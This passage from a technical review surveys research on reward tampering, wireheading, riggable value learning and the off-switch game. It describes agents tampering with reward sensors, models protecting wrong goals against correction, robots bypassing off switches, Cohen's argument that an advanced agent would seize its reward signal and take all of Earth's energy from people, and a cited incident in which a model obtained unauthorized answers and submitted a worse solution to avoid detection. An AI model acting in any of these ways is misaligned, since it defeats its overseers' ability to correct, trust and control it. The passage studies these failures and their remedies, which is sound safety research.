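In the chess example, the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has no idea which positions are good, so C gives each reward a probability of 1/3. If the agent rewires its sensors to report 1, B gives that reward a probability of 1 while C still gives it 1/3. Because the two differ, the agent is not allowed to rewire them. The designers only need to compare two of the agent's probabilities, so they don't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor or be able to recognize a deluded state in the agent's model.

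The proof that this removes the incentive to wirehead takes a few lines. For an action that passes the test, replace B(r | s) with C(r | s) and write out the agent's new beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s,r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r \mid s,u)}{C(r \mid s)} = C(u)\sum_r C(r \mid s,u) = C(u)$$

The last step works because the probabilities of the possible rewards add up to 1. On average, then, the reward leaves the agent's belief in each utility function where it was, which is conservation of expected ethics. Putting this result into V(a) gives

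$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

The formula no longer includes the observed reward, so the agent can do well only by reaching states that are good according to its current beliefs about the utility function.

In another example, the agent chooses between a neutral position and a lost game, and can also set its sensors as it likes. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the true utility function, which scores the neutral position 0 and the loss −1, and 1/3 to a perverse one, which scores the neutral position 0 and the loss 1. Without the test, the agent loses on purpose and makes its sensors report a reward of 1. That reward would rule out the true function, so the agent expects to become certain that losing is good and values the plan at 1. The test forbids this plan because, under C, a reward of 1 after a loss has a probability of only 1/3. Losing without manipulating the sensors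 has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position, which has a value of 0.

Some delusions still pass. Both utility functions assign 0 to the neutral position, so the agent could make its sensors always report 0 there. (Everitt and Hutter say that this delusion also passes after a loss, but C assigns zero probability to a reward of 0 in that state, so their definition excludes it.) They assume that an agent with no incentive to tamper won't do so, since tampering normally takes deliberate effort. The observed reward then equals the inner reward, and the agent can learn the true utility function from it.

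A bigger limitation is that the agent receives its only reward after its only action, so nothing it learns can affect what it does. Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions to future work, but they explain why designers couldn't just build an agent to maximize the final formula over a longer life. If C(u) stayed fixed, the agent would never learn. If it changed after each reward, the agent would resist the changes, like any agent that learns by replacing its utility function. Their agent instead plans with its future beliefs, as Dewey's does.

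### A small experiment and a comparison

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four sensor settings. The sensors could report rewards accurately, reverse their sign, always report −3, or always report 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. Each agent could go directly to any state.

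The reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensors reported 3. The other agent first worked out C from B to high precision, then chose among the actions that passed the test. Under most parameter settings, those actions led only to states with accurate sensors. Even actions leading to sensors that reversed the reward's sign usually failed the test.

Their comparison of four designs summarizes the case for the method:

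| Agent | Easy to control | Avoids wireheading | What designers must specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | Yes | No | Nothing further |
| Agent with a fixed utility function over states | No | Yes | The utility function |
| Value learner | Depends | Depends | Probability of each utility function given the observations |
| Value reinforcement learner with the test | Yes | Yes | The prior C(u) |

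The result in the last row depends on the quality of C(u). Whenever the sensors report rewards accurately, B and C must agree on the probability of every reward, or the test would also exclude actions that keep the sensors accurate. For example, if a move's probability of winning is 0.34 under B and 0.33 under C, the agent is not allowed to play it.

One way to find a suitable C is to start from B. Designers choose a few states in which they know the sensors are honest, perhaps by running the agent under supervision, and solve the equations

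$$B(r \mid s) = \sum_u C(u)\,C(r \mid s,u)$$

for the unknown prior. Each state supplies one equation for each possible reward. With seven rewards and ten utility functions, one state isn't enough, but two well-chosen states were enough in the experiment. However, Everitt and Hutter had built the agent's B from a prior over the same ten functions, so a matching C was certain to exist. In a realistic case, none of the candidate functions might be right and the equations might have no exact solution.

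Designers could instead start from C and construct B to match, but they would then have to specify how every state of the world distorts the reward, which Everitt and Hutter fear is too hard in most settings. If designers could specify this, the agent could maximize the expected inner reward and wouldn't need the test.

Everitt and Hutter also ask whether approximate agreement would be enough. For a single action, the damage is easy to limit, because V(a) is the expected observed reward. If the rewards are −1, 0 and 1 and the test allows a difference of 0.01 in each probability, tampering can add at most 0.02 to the action's value. These gains could add up over a long life.

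A candidate utility function that scores the observed reward itself is consistent with every reward the agent could receive, including rewards the agent has tampered with. No evidence can eliminate this candidate, so it needs a very low prior probability.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that take many actions and learn their goal while pursuing it. The paper's "reward functions" score complete histories, so they are utility functions like Dewey's. The learning process gives the probability of each utility function R after a complete history h.

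Such a process is uninfluenceable if the agent is only discovering a fact about its environment. Formally, each environment μ must have its own fixed probabilities η(R | μ) for the utility functions, such that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu \eta(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change η. Unriggability is a weaker condition, similar to conservation of expected ethics. A process is unriggable if the probability-weighted average of the utility functions the agent might learn is the same whatever policy it follows.

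The paper's example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is the easier goal and is worth 10, while being a doctor is worth 1. Whether this learning rule is safe depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's belief | The learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
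| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent has a 50% chance of saying banker, so the child can't change the average by choosing whom to ask. But suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. The right career is then banking if the child asks the mother and medicine if the child asks the father. Facts about the family don't determine the right career, so the process isn't uninfluenceable.

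Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average utility function after every history. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, but the uninfluenceable one may learn strange goals. For the child whose parents both say banker, it learns 3/2 times the banker function minus 1/2 times the doctor function.

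An unriggable process can still let an agent reverse its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two goals but not the sides, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

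A riggable process can also lead an agent to make a choice that is certain to be worse for every goal it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother lowers utility by 1 under both career goals, and the child knows that she will say banker and the father will say doctor. Asking her is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks her, even though asking her is worse by 1 under either goal taken alone. An agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when one can replace its utility functions with others, in a way that preserves averages between them, so that the best policy makes such a choice.

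### Learning what would have happened without the agent

Their remedy works for any learning process. Designers choose a default policy π and define the right utility function as the one that the process would have produced if the agent had followed π:

$$\eta_\pi(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\,P(R \mid h)$$

For example, people might tell an agent to pursue whatever goal they write on a card in an hour. The agent could write the card itself. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal they would have written if they had never switched it on, a forged card is no evidence of that goal. *Value learners & wireheading* suggested using a false model in which the agent has no influence on people's corrections. Under this remedy, the agent can know exactly how much influence it has, because its goal is defined by what people would have written without it.

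Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply the idea to a robot at a concert that hands out wristbands to adults and later serves drinks. It earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. People check only 1% of its wristband decisions and deduct 1 for each mistake they find. Giving a wristband to someone who looks underage is worth about 0.99 to the robot, and refusing is worth 0, so it gives everyone a wristband. The remedy rewards it for serving people who would have a wristband if it had always checked their identity documents. It then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

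Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy in a small grid. The agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and it lost 0.1 for each step. It could first visit its father, one square away, or its mother, two squares away. If it asked neither, it remained evenly split between the two goals. The default policy was to visit the mother, so the right goal was by definition the one she would name. The table compares the value the ordinary agent assigned to its policy with the policy's value under the right goal.

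| What the agent believes | Ordinary agent's own estimate | Its true value | Agent with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother says banker, the father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to its mother to hear an answer it already knows, because only hearing it makes the banker goal certain. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, since any answer would commit it to the less rewarding goal. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer. The score of 2.45 is low partly because the mother's answer is counted as correct, but the result when both parents say doctor doesn't depend on that choice.

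The remedy also assumes there is a definite answer to what people would have wanted. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study people whose preferences change. Their example is Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. If the AI scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so converting him gives a positive total over more than two steps. If the AI uses only his initial preferences, it leaves him alone, but if Bob had started as a believer, he would stay one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences should count. All of them either reward some undesirable influence or make the AI so cautious that it often does nothing.

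Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge a practical drawback. A learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging must get a great deal right beforehand. Even in the child example, they would have to define "parent" and "asking" in terms that the agent could not reinterpret. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and to change later.

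## Causal diagrams of reward tampering, and evidence from trained models

The test in value reinforcement learning works only if designers can give the agent suitable beliefs about the rewards it should expect. A year later, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied what an agent can learn about its goal without such beliefs. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treats wireheading as one of several ways in which observed reward can differ from the reward designers intended. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. A household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor.

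### Corrupted rewards

In their model, each state s of the world has a true reward ṙ between 0 and 1, but the agent receives

$$\hat r = C_s(\dot r)$$

where C_s, the corruption function, plays the same part as the delusion function in value reinforcement learning. The agent's regret is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew from the start which rewards were true.

If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, no agent can be sure of doing well. Suppose a robot can bake cakes or stand in the shower, and observes a reward of 1 for both. In one possible world the cakes are really worth 1 and the shower 0, and in another the values are reversed. A robot that spends x of 100 steps in the shower earns 100 − x in the first world and x in the second. A robot that knew which world it was in would earn 100, so the uninformed robot falls at least 50 short in one of the two.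 The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this example by pairing every possible world with one in which each true reward ṙ becomes 1 − ṙ and the observed rewards stay the same. The worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

An agent may do badly even under quite generous assumptions. Suppose it can move freely between ten states that show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and it knows that at most two of these are wrong. It is then possible that the true rewards of the states showing 1 and 0.1 are swapped, in which case an agent that settles in the state showing 1 gets 0.9 less than it could at every step. With 1,000 such states, the loss could be 0.999. The same can happen to an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward, because nothing it observes would reveal the swap. This is a worst case, though, and if the agent has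 good reason to think such swaps are rare, the state showing 1 is a sensible choice.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence to correct an observed reward that is too high. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could learn in the kitchen that standing in the shower is worthless. Stories and people's occasional careful judgements could supply such feedback. If feedback is corrupted in at most q states, the agent can find the true reward of any state that it can assess from more than 2q states by taking a majority vote. One state is enough if the agent knows that feedback there is safe. The result suits faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is, but a majority vote would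 not correct a mistake that people make consistently.

### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates two failures that the early papers had often discussed together. An agent can tamper with its reward function, for instance by rewriting the program that computes its reward or by manipulating the feedback that trains this program. Or it can tamper with the program's inputs, as when a delusion box supplies false pictures. The racing boat exploited a badly chosen score without tampering with the reward function or its inputs, so a remedy for tampering wouldn't have stopped it.

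Causal influence diagrams can help identify when an agent may have a reason to tamper with its reward. They show the agent's actions, its rewards and other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions through that variable to a reward. Let A₁ be the first action, S₂ the next state, Θ₂ the reward function in force at step 2, and R₂ the reward. The intended chain is A₁ → S₂ → R₂, but if the agent can alter the reward function, the diagram also contains A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. The agent can't have an incentive to tamper with the reward function as a means to reward without this second chain, but the chain's presence doesn't prove that it has one.

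Their main example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly pays 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the two values between 1 and −1. Several of the earlier proposals correspond to different ways of planning in this grid:

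| How the agent judges a plan | What it does | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| By whatever reward function will then be in force | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth 1 and collects both | Hedonistic agent |
| By its present function, foreseeing that a new one would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Realistic agent |
| By its present function, ignoring the effect of later changes | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds | Ignorant agent |
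| By the intended function, about which it is uncertain | Visits the user to learn, then collects diamonds | Dewey's value learner, if the right function is settled in advance |
| By the function that a safe default policy would have led to | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds | Armstrong's counterfactual remedy |

### Optimizing the present reward function

The second and third agents in the table both evaluate the future using their current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace this rule to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and also find it in papers by Dewey and by Orseau and Ring.

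Their analysis is more favourable to the ignorant agent than the 2016 paper on self-modification was. That paper preferred the realistic agent because it protects its goal, whereas the ignorant one might damage itself by accident. In the grid, however, the goal is wrong, and the realistic agent still protects it, while the ignorant agent has no reason to prevent its correction. Designers therefore have to choose between protecting the agent from accidental self-damage and being able to correct it later.

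Both results require the reward function to be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, an agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The Simpleton Gambit violates the same condition. The function must also score states of the world, not the reward function in force in those states. For a realistic agent, reward functions must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter its function just to learn from the user's reaction.

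The two learning agents can plan for future corrections. Under similar assumptions, their only reason to influence what people tell them is to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, but it might also lead an agent to interrogate its user by force.

### Rewards computed from beliefs

None of this protects the reward function's inputs. In a second grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over parts of its camera lens. The reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. A reward maximizer covers all four squares with fake diamonds and walks to the goal.

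One remedy is to score the agent's whole history, as Dewey proposed. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a suitable function exists, since it could give reward only while the agent has followed that policy exactly. But designers who could write this function could program the policy directly, so the proof doesn't help them with the problem that Dewey's fixed utility function left open.

The other remedy restates Hibbard's model-based utility function. The reward function takes the agent's beliefs as its input, so the agent earns nothing for fake diamonds it remembers taping to its lens. Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard had shown only in specific cases how this works, and their diagrams show a new weak point, the model that produces the beliefs.

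Suppose a model stores its beliefs as two numbers, the probability that a bridge stands and the probability that it doesn't, and the reward is the first number. With beliefs of (0.1, 0.9), the reward is 0.1. If retraining makes the model store the numbers in the opposite order, the same beliefs become (0.9, 0.1) and the reward rises to 0.9, although nothing about the bridge has changed. An agent that maximizes the reward its future model will produce has a reason to cause this change. This is belief tampering, and Hibbard's examples avoid it because they keep the model fixed after training.

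The solution is again to use the current version, here the current model, to evaluate the future. An agent that foresees the effects of a new model may then protect the old one, even from improvements. It could accept an improvement if the reward function changed to match, which de Blanc's translation between models was meant to achieve. An agent that ignores the effects of later changes has no reason to interfere with retraining. Both agents are still unsafe if the reward function misinterprets their beliefs, because they could seek out situations that produce the misinterpreted beliefs. The beliefs must also include the relevant facts, and training a model only to predict observations does not favor representing a bridge that no observation could reveal.

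### Universal agents with other utilities

The causal diagrams use a finite set of states, whereas Hutter's setting allows any computable environment and histories of any length. The early papers mostly put a utility function into AIXI's formula without checking that the result made sense for infinite histories. Wyeth and Hutter check this in the 2025 paper that contains the risky double reward.

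Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent gets 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses it. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future make very little difference.

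Some of AIXI's programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be read as a chance of death or as ignorance. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for an observation that leads to a utility of 1 and 0.3 for one that leads to 0.2. If the missing 0.1 is a chance of death with utility 0, the expected utility is 0.66. If it is ignorance, a cautious agent can assign it to the worse observation and get 0.68. The second reading makes the value easier for a computer to approximate in some cases, but Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies such pessimism.

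Their theorem covers a very wide class of goals, including discounted reward and goals that a faked observation would satisfy. It gives the alternatives to reward a sound theoretical basis, whether or not they are safe.

### Agents inside their world

With any of these utility functions, AIXI is still separate from its environment, and it can't add itself to its list of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. If the world contains a second AIXI, the first one's list doesn't include the true environment.

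In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) test the most direct repair, predicting the agent's actions and observations together as one sequence produced by one program. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It can fail even in a very simple environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct observations falls towards zero, while the probability that AIXI assigns stays above a fixed level. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 solves this for deterministic environments. The failure also requires an adversary to choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself.

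Wyeth and Hutter prefer an older design, reflective AIXI, in which the agent and its environment can both consult an oracle that answers questions about programs like themselves. The true world can then be among the agent's hypotheses, and a computer can approximate the design ever more closely. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself. Wyeth and Hutter are more doubtful about Orseau and Ring's fully embedded agent, which is just a string of bits in the environment's memory, because they think a model with so few assumptions may not teach us much about intelligence.

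### Why an advanced agent might seize the signal

In 2003, Hutter expected AIXI to resist hacking its reward. But in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent would try to control its reward, because it can't learn from the reward what the reward is for.

*Hear This Idea's Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview, illustrates this with a magic box that always displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The agent could explain its past rewards as the number on the box or as the number the camera sees. Normally both explanations predict the same reward. To test them, the agent could hold a piece of paper showing a 1 in front of the camera. If its reward rises to 1, the first explanation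 is wrong. No observation could refute the second, because the agent's reward does come from the camera.

The test can be worthwhile even if the agent doubts the second explanation. Suppose the agent gives that explanation a probability of 0.1, expects a reward of 0.5 per step from honest work, and would lose one step's reward by testing. If the explanation is correct, controlling the camera would raise its reward by 0.5 per step, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for each remaining step. This gain exceeds the lost reward when more than ten steps remain. With 1,000 steps left, the agent would give up 0.5 for an expected gain of 50.

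In an essay for a prize competition, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen restates the paper's six assumptions. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about an unknown environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and probably acts on them rationally.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical signal.
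4. A test that separates this hypothesis from the intended one is possible and costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four give the agent a reason to take control of the signal, and the last two suggest that it would succeed against human opposition. Cohen concludes that the agent would cause everyone to die. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains that more energy can always reduce the risk that something will damage the camera, so the agent would compete with people for all the energy on Earth.

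Cohen accepts that some designs break the assumptions. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards might be strongly biased towards believing that its goal is to win at chess (3). When few steps are left, the test isn't worth running (4). A pessimistic agent might avoid the test (2). *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops this last option with a pessimistic version of AIXI that sometimes hands control to trusted mentors.

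Cohen also rejects the remedies from the causal diagrams. He considers tampering with a known reward function a false problem for agents that plan with a model, since they don't need to model the function as something they could change. He says the remedy for input tampering requires a perfect world model written by hand. That overstates the requirement, because belief-based rewards can use a learned model. But designers would still need a reward function that correctly computes reward from the learned beliefs, and nobody has shown how to build one for the real world.

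### Whether training produces reward maximizers

Another reply is that Cohen's argument may not apply to trained systems, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and the resulting policy need not have any concept of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

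Cohen answers with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to find out what produces the score and then pursue it. Once it has learned to do this in games, it should at least consider the same strategy elsewhere. This is a good argument that a general agent needs the ability to pursue a reward signal, but a weaker one that the agent will want to control the signal whenever it can, since a person can know that a drug would feel wonderful and refuse it for that reason.

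Experiments can test whether training produces agents that behave like ideal reward maximizers. They can't refute the early theorems, which are only about what an ideal reward maximizer would do.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) studies small reinforcement learners that receive an additional, internally generated reward while they learn to find a key and open a door. All 20 agents solved the task when they couldn't tamper with this reward. When they had an extra action that reset it, only 4 of 20 did, and their average learning score fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Agents without the additional reward scored 0.286, though they used different random seeds. This suggests that a reward that helps agents learn can become worse than no additional reward if they can tamper with it. But the agents did not become the single-minded tamperers described in the theorems. Late in training, they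 used the reset on only 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for an agent acting at random.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether a language model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. They avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize a test.

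They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were checkpoints saved at different stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| o3 checkpoint | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
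| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of beliefs about the grader thus grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the main change was that it became much more honest once it believed honesty would be rewarded. Across 14 other coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed style preferences, while their response to conflicts between other authorities changed much less. In a separate test, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, shifted by 33 points towards the grader's preference, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

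These results count against the view that trained policies never represent reward, at least for these checkpoints. They don't establish that the models value reward for its own sake, since a model might also please its grader to protect some other goal. Breaking a promise also didn't alter the reward function or its inputs. In terms of the causal diagrams, the experiment measured a motive that could lead to tampering, but the models had no delusion box to use.

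One incident that Højmark and colleagues cite from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model comes closer. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that cared only about its score on that task would have submitted the perfect answer, but the model gave up part of the score to avoid discovery, much as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner would give up immediate reward to keep control of the reward signal.

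## Assistance games and what they share with the early proposals

In an assistance game, the machine's payoff is how well things turn out for a particular person, and the machine has to infer from the person's behavior what they want. It receives no score, unlike most of the agents in the tampering studies, which get one from a sensor, a grader or a program of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, defined the game in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

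### The rules of the game

A human and a robot act in the same world. Before they begin, chance picks a starting state and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only how probable each value is. At each step, both see the state s, both choose an action, and each then sees what the other did. They share the payoff

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

where a^H is the human's action and a^R is the robot's. The robot's choices can depend on the states and actions it has seen, but not on the payoffs, which it can't calculate without knowing θ.

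A robot that inferred a person's reward function and copied it might watch someone make coffee every morning and end up trying to get coffee for itself. Sezener left designers to solve this problem by adapting the inferred values. The problem doesn't arise in the assistance game, because the robot and the person share a payoff, so the robot's goal is for the person to get the coffee.

The best solution is the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total payoff. Finding such a pair is usually extremely hard when two players know different things. Here θ is the only private information, so the problem reduces to one for a single imaginary coordinator, who tells the human what to do for each possible θ and tells the robot how to respond. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative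 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. But the optimal pair is what the players could achieve by agreeing on their policies beforehand, which real people don't do with their machines.

### Why a person might teach

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not always the best way to act when a robot is learning from the person's behavior.

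In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human first makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each item, worth 1. The robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5, estimate it at the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human thus gives up 0.02 in the first step to gain 4.1 from the robot's production.

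Making one of each yields a total of 51, and making staples yields 92(1 − θ). The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), whereas the expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

A human who teaches the robot can also remove ambiguity that would remain if the robot only watched. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot using plain inverse inference may stay unsure of the goal however rational the human is. For example, a person making tea might have only one good first step, filling the kettle, while a person making coffee could equally well start by filling the kettle or grinding beans. If tea and coffee are equally likely at first, seeing the kettle filled raises the probability of tea only to 2/3. A person who knew that the robot was watching could always grind beans first when making coffee, so that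 filling the kettle would certainly mean tea.

### Comparison with Dewey's value learner

Dewey's value learner and the robot in an assistance game both average over possible goals, weighted by how probable the evidence makes them. Most parts of Dewey's rule have a counterpart in the game:

| Dewey's value learner | Assistance game |
|---|---|
| A pool of utility functions over histories | A payoff function with an unknown parameter θ |
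| P₁, which predicts histories | The rules by which the world changes, together with the human's policy |
| P₂, the probability of each utility function given a history, which designers must supply | The probability of each θ, which follows from the prior and the human's policy |
| People are part of the environment | The human is a second player who wants the robot to succeed |

The third row is the main advance, because Bayes' rule now supplies what Dewey left open:

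$$P(\theta \mid h) \propto P(\theta) \prod_t \pi^H(a^H_t \mid h_{<t}, \theta)$$

Here π^H is the human's policy, and h_{<t} is everything that happened before step t. Take the guest who is equally likely to want tea or coffee. If guests ask for the drink they want 90% of the time, hearing "tea" raises the probability that the guest wants tea to 0.9. If guests politely ask for tea whatever they want, that probability stays at 0.5.

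Because chance settles θ before the robot acts, Dewey's claim that a value learner can't purposefully shift its beliefs is true here.

The designers must now supply π^H, the human's policy. A fully rational player would teach the robot, but people also make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't separate mistakes from preferences. The game therefore turns Dewey's open question about evidence into a question about human psychology, which researchers can at least study.

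### The off-switch game

Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether this still holds when the machine is uncertain about the goal. Their robot has a plan worth U to the human, but doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

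In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells Russell's example of a robot, Rob, that might book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

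In general, a rational human allows the plan exactly when U is not negative, and the robot's gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \min\{\Pr(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\ \Pr(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\}$$

For the hotel, Rob gains 8, the smaller of 18 and 8. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan might be either good or bad, even if it is nearly sure which. For example, with values from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

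The robot waits because Alice's decision depends on what the plan is worth to her. If lightning had a 40% chance of stopping the booking, waiting for the storm to pass would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6.

A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from asking. If it is sure that the booking is worth 10 and thinks that Alice will wrongly refuse 1% of the time, asking is worth 9.9, so it books without asking. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also conclude that, with humans of limited rationality, a machine will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

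Uncertainty isn't always enough when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where π̇^H is how steeply the human's probability of allowing the plan rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Suppose that the plan is worth 10 on average, and that the human allows a worthless plan half the time and becomes half a percentage point more likely to allow it for each unit of utility. The human then overrules the robot 45% of the time. If σ is 20, Δ is 400 × 0.005 − 10 × 0.45 = −2.5, and the robot bypasses the switch. If σ is 40, Δ is about 3.5 and it waits. *A Game-Theoretic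 Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

A robot made as uncertain as possible would have trouble picking a plan worth proposing, and the loss grows with the number of plans it has to choose from. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human did best when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence it had. They also point out that their robot's only source of information is the human's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

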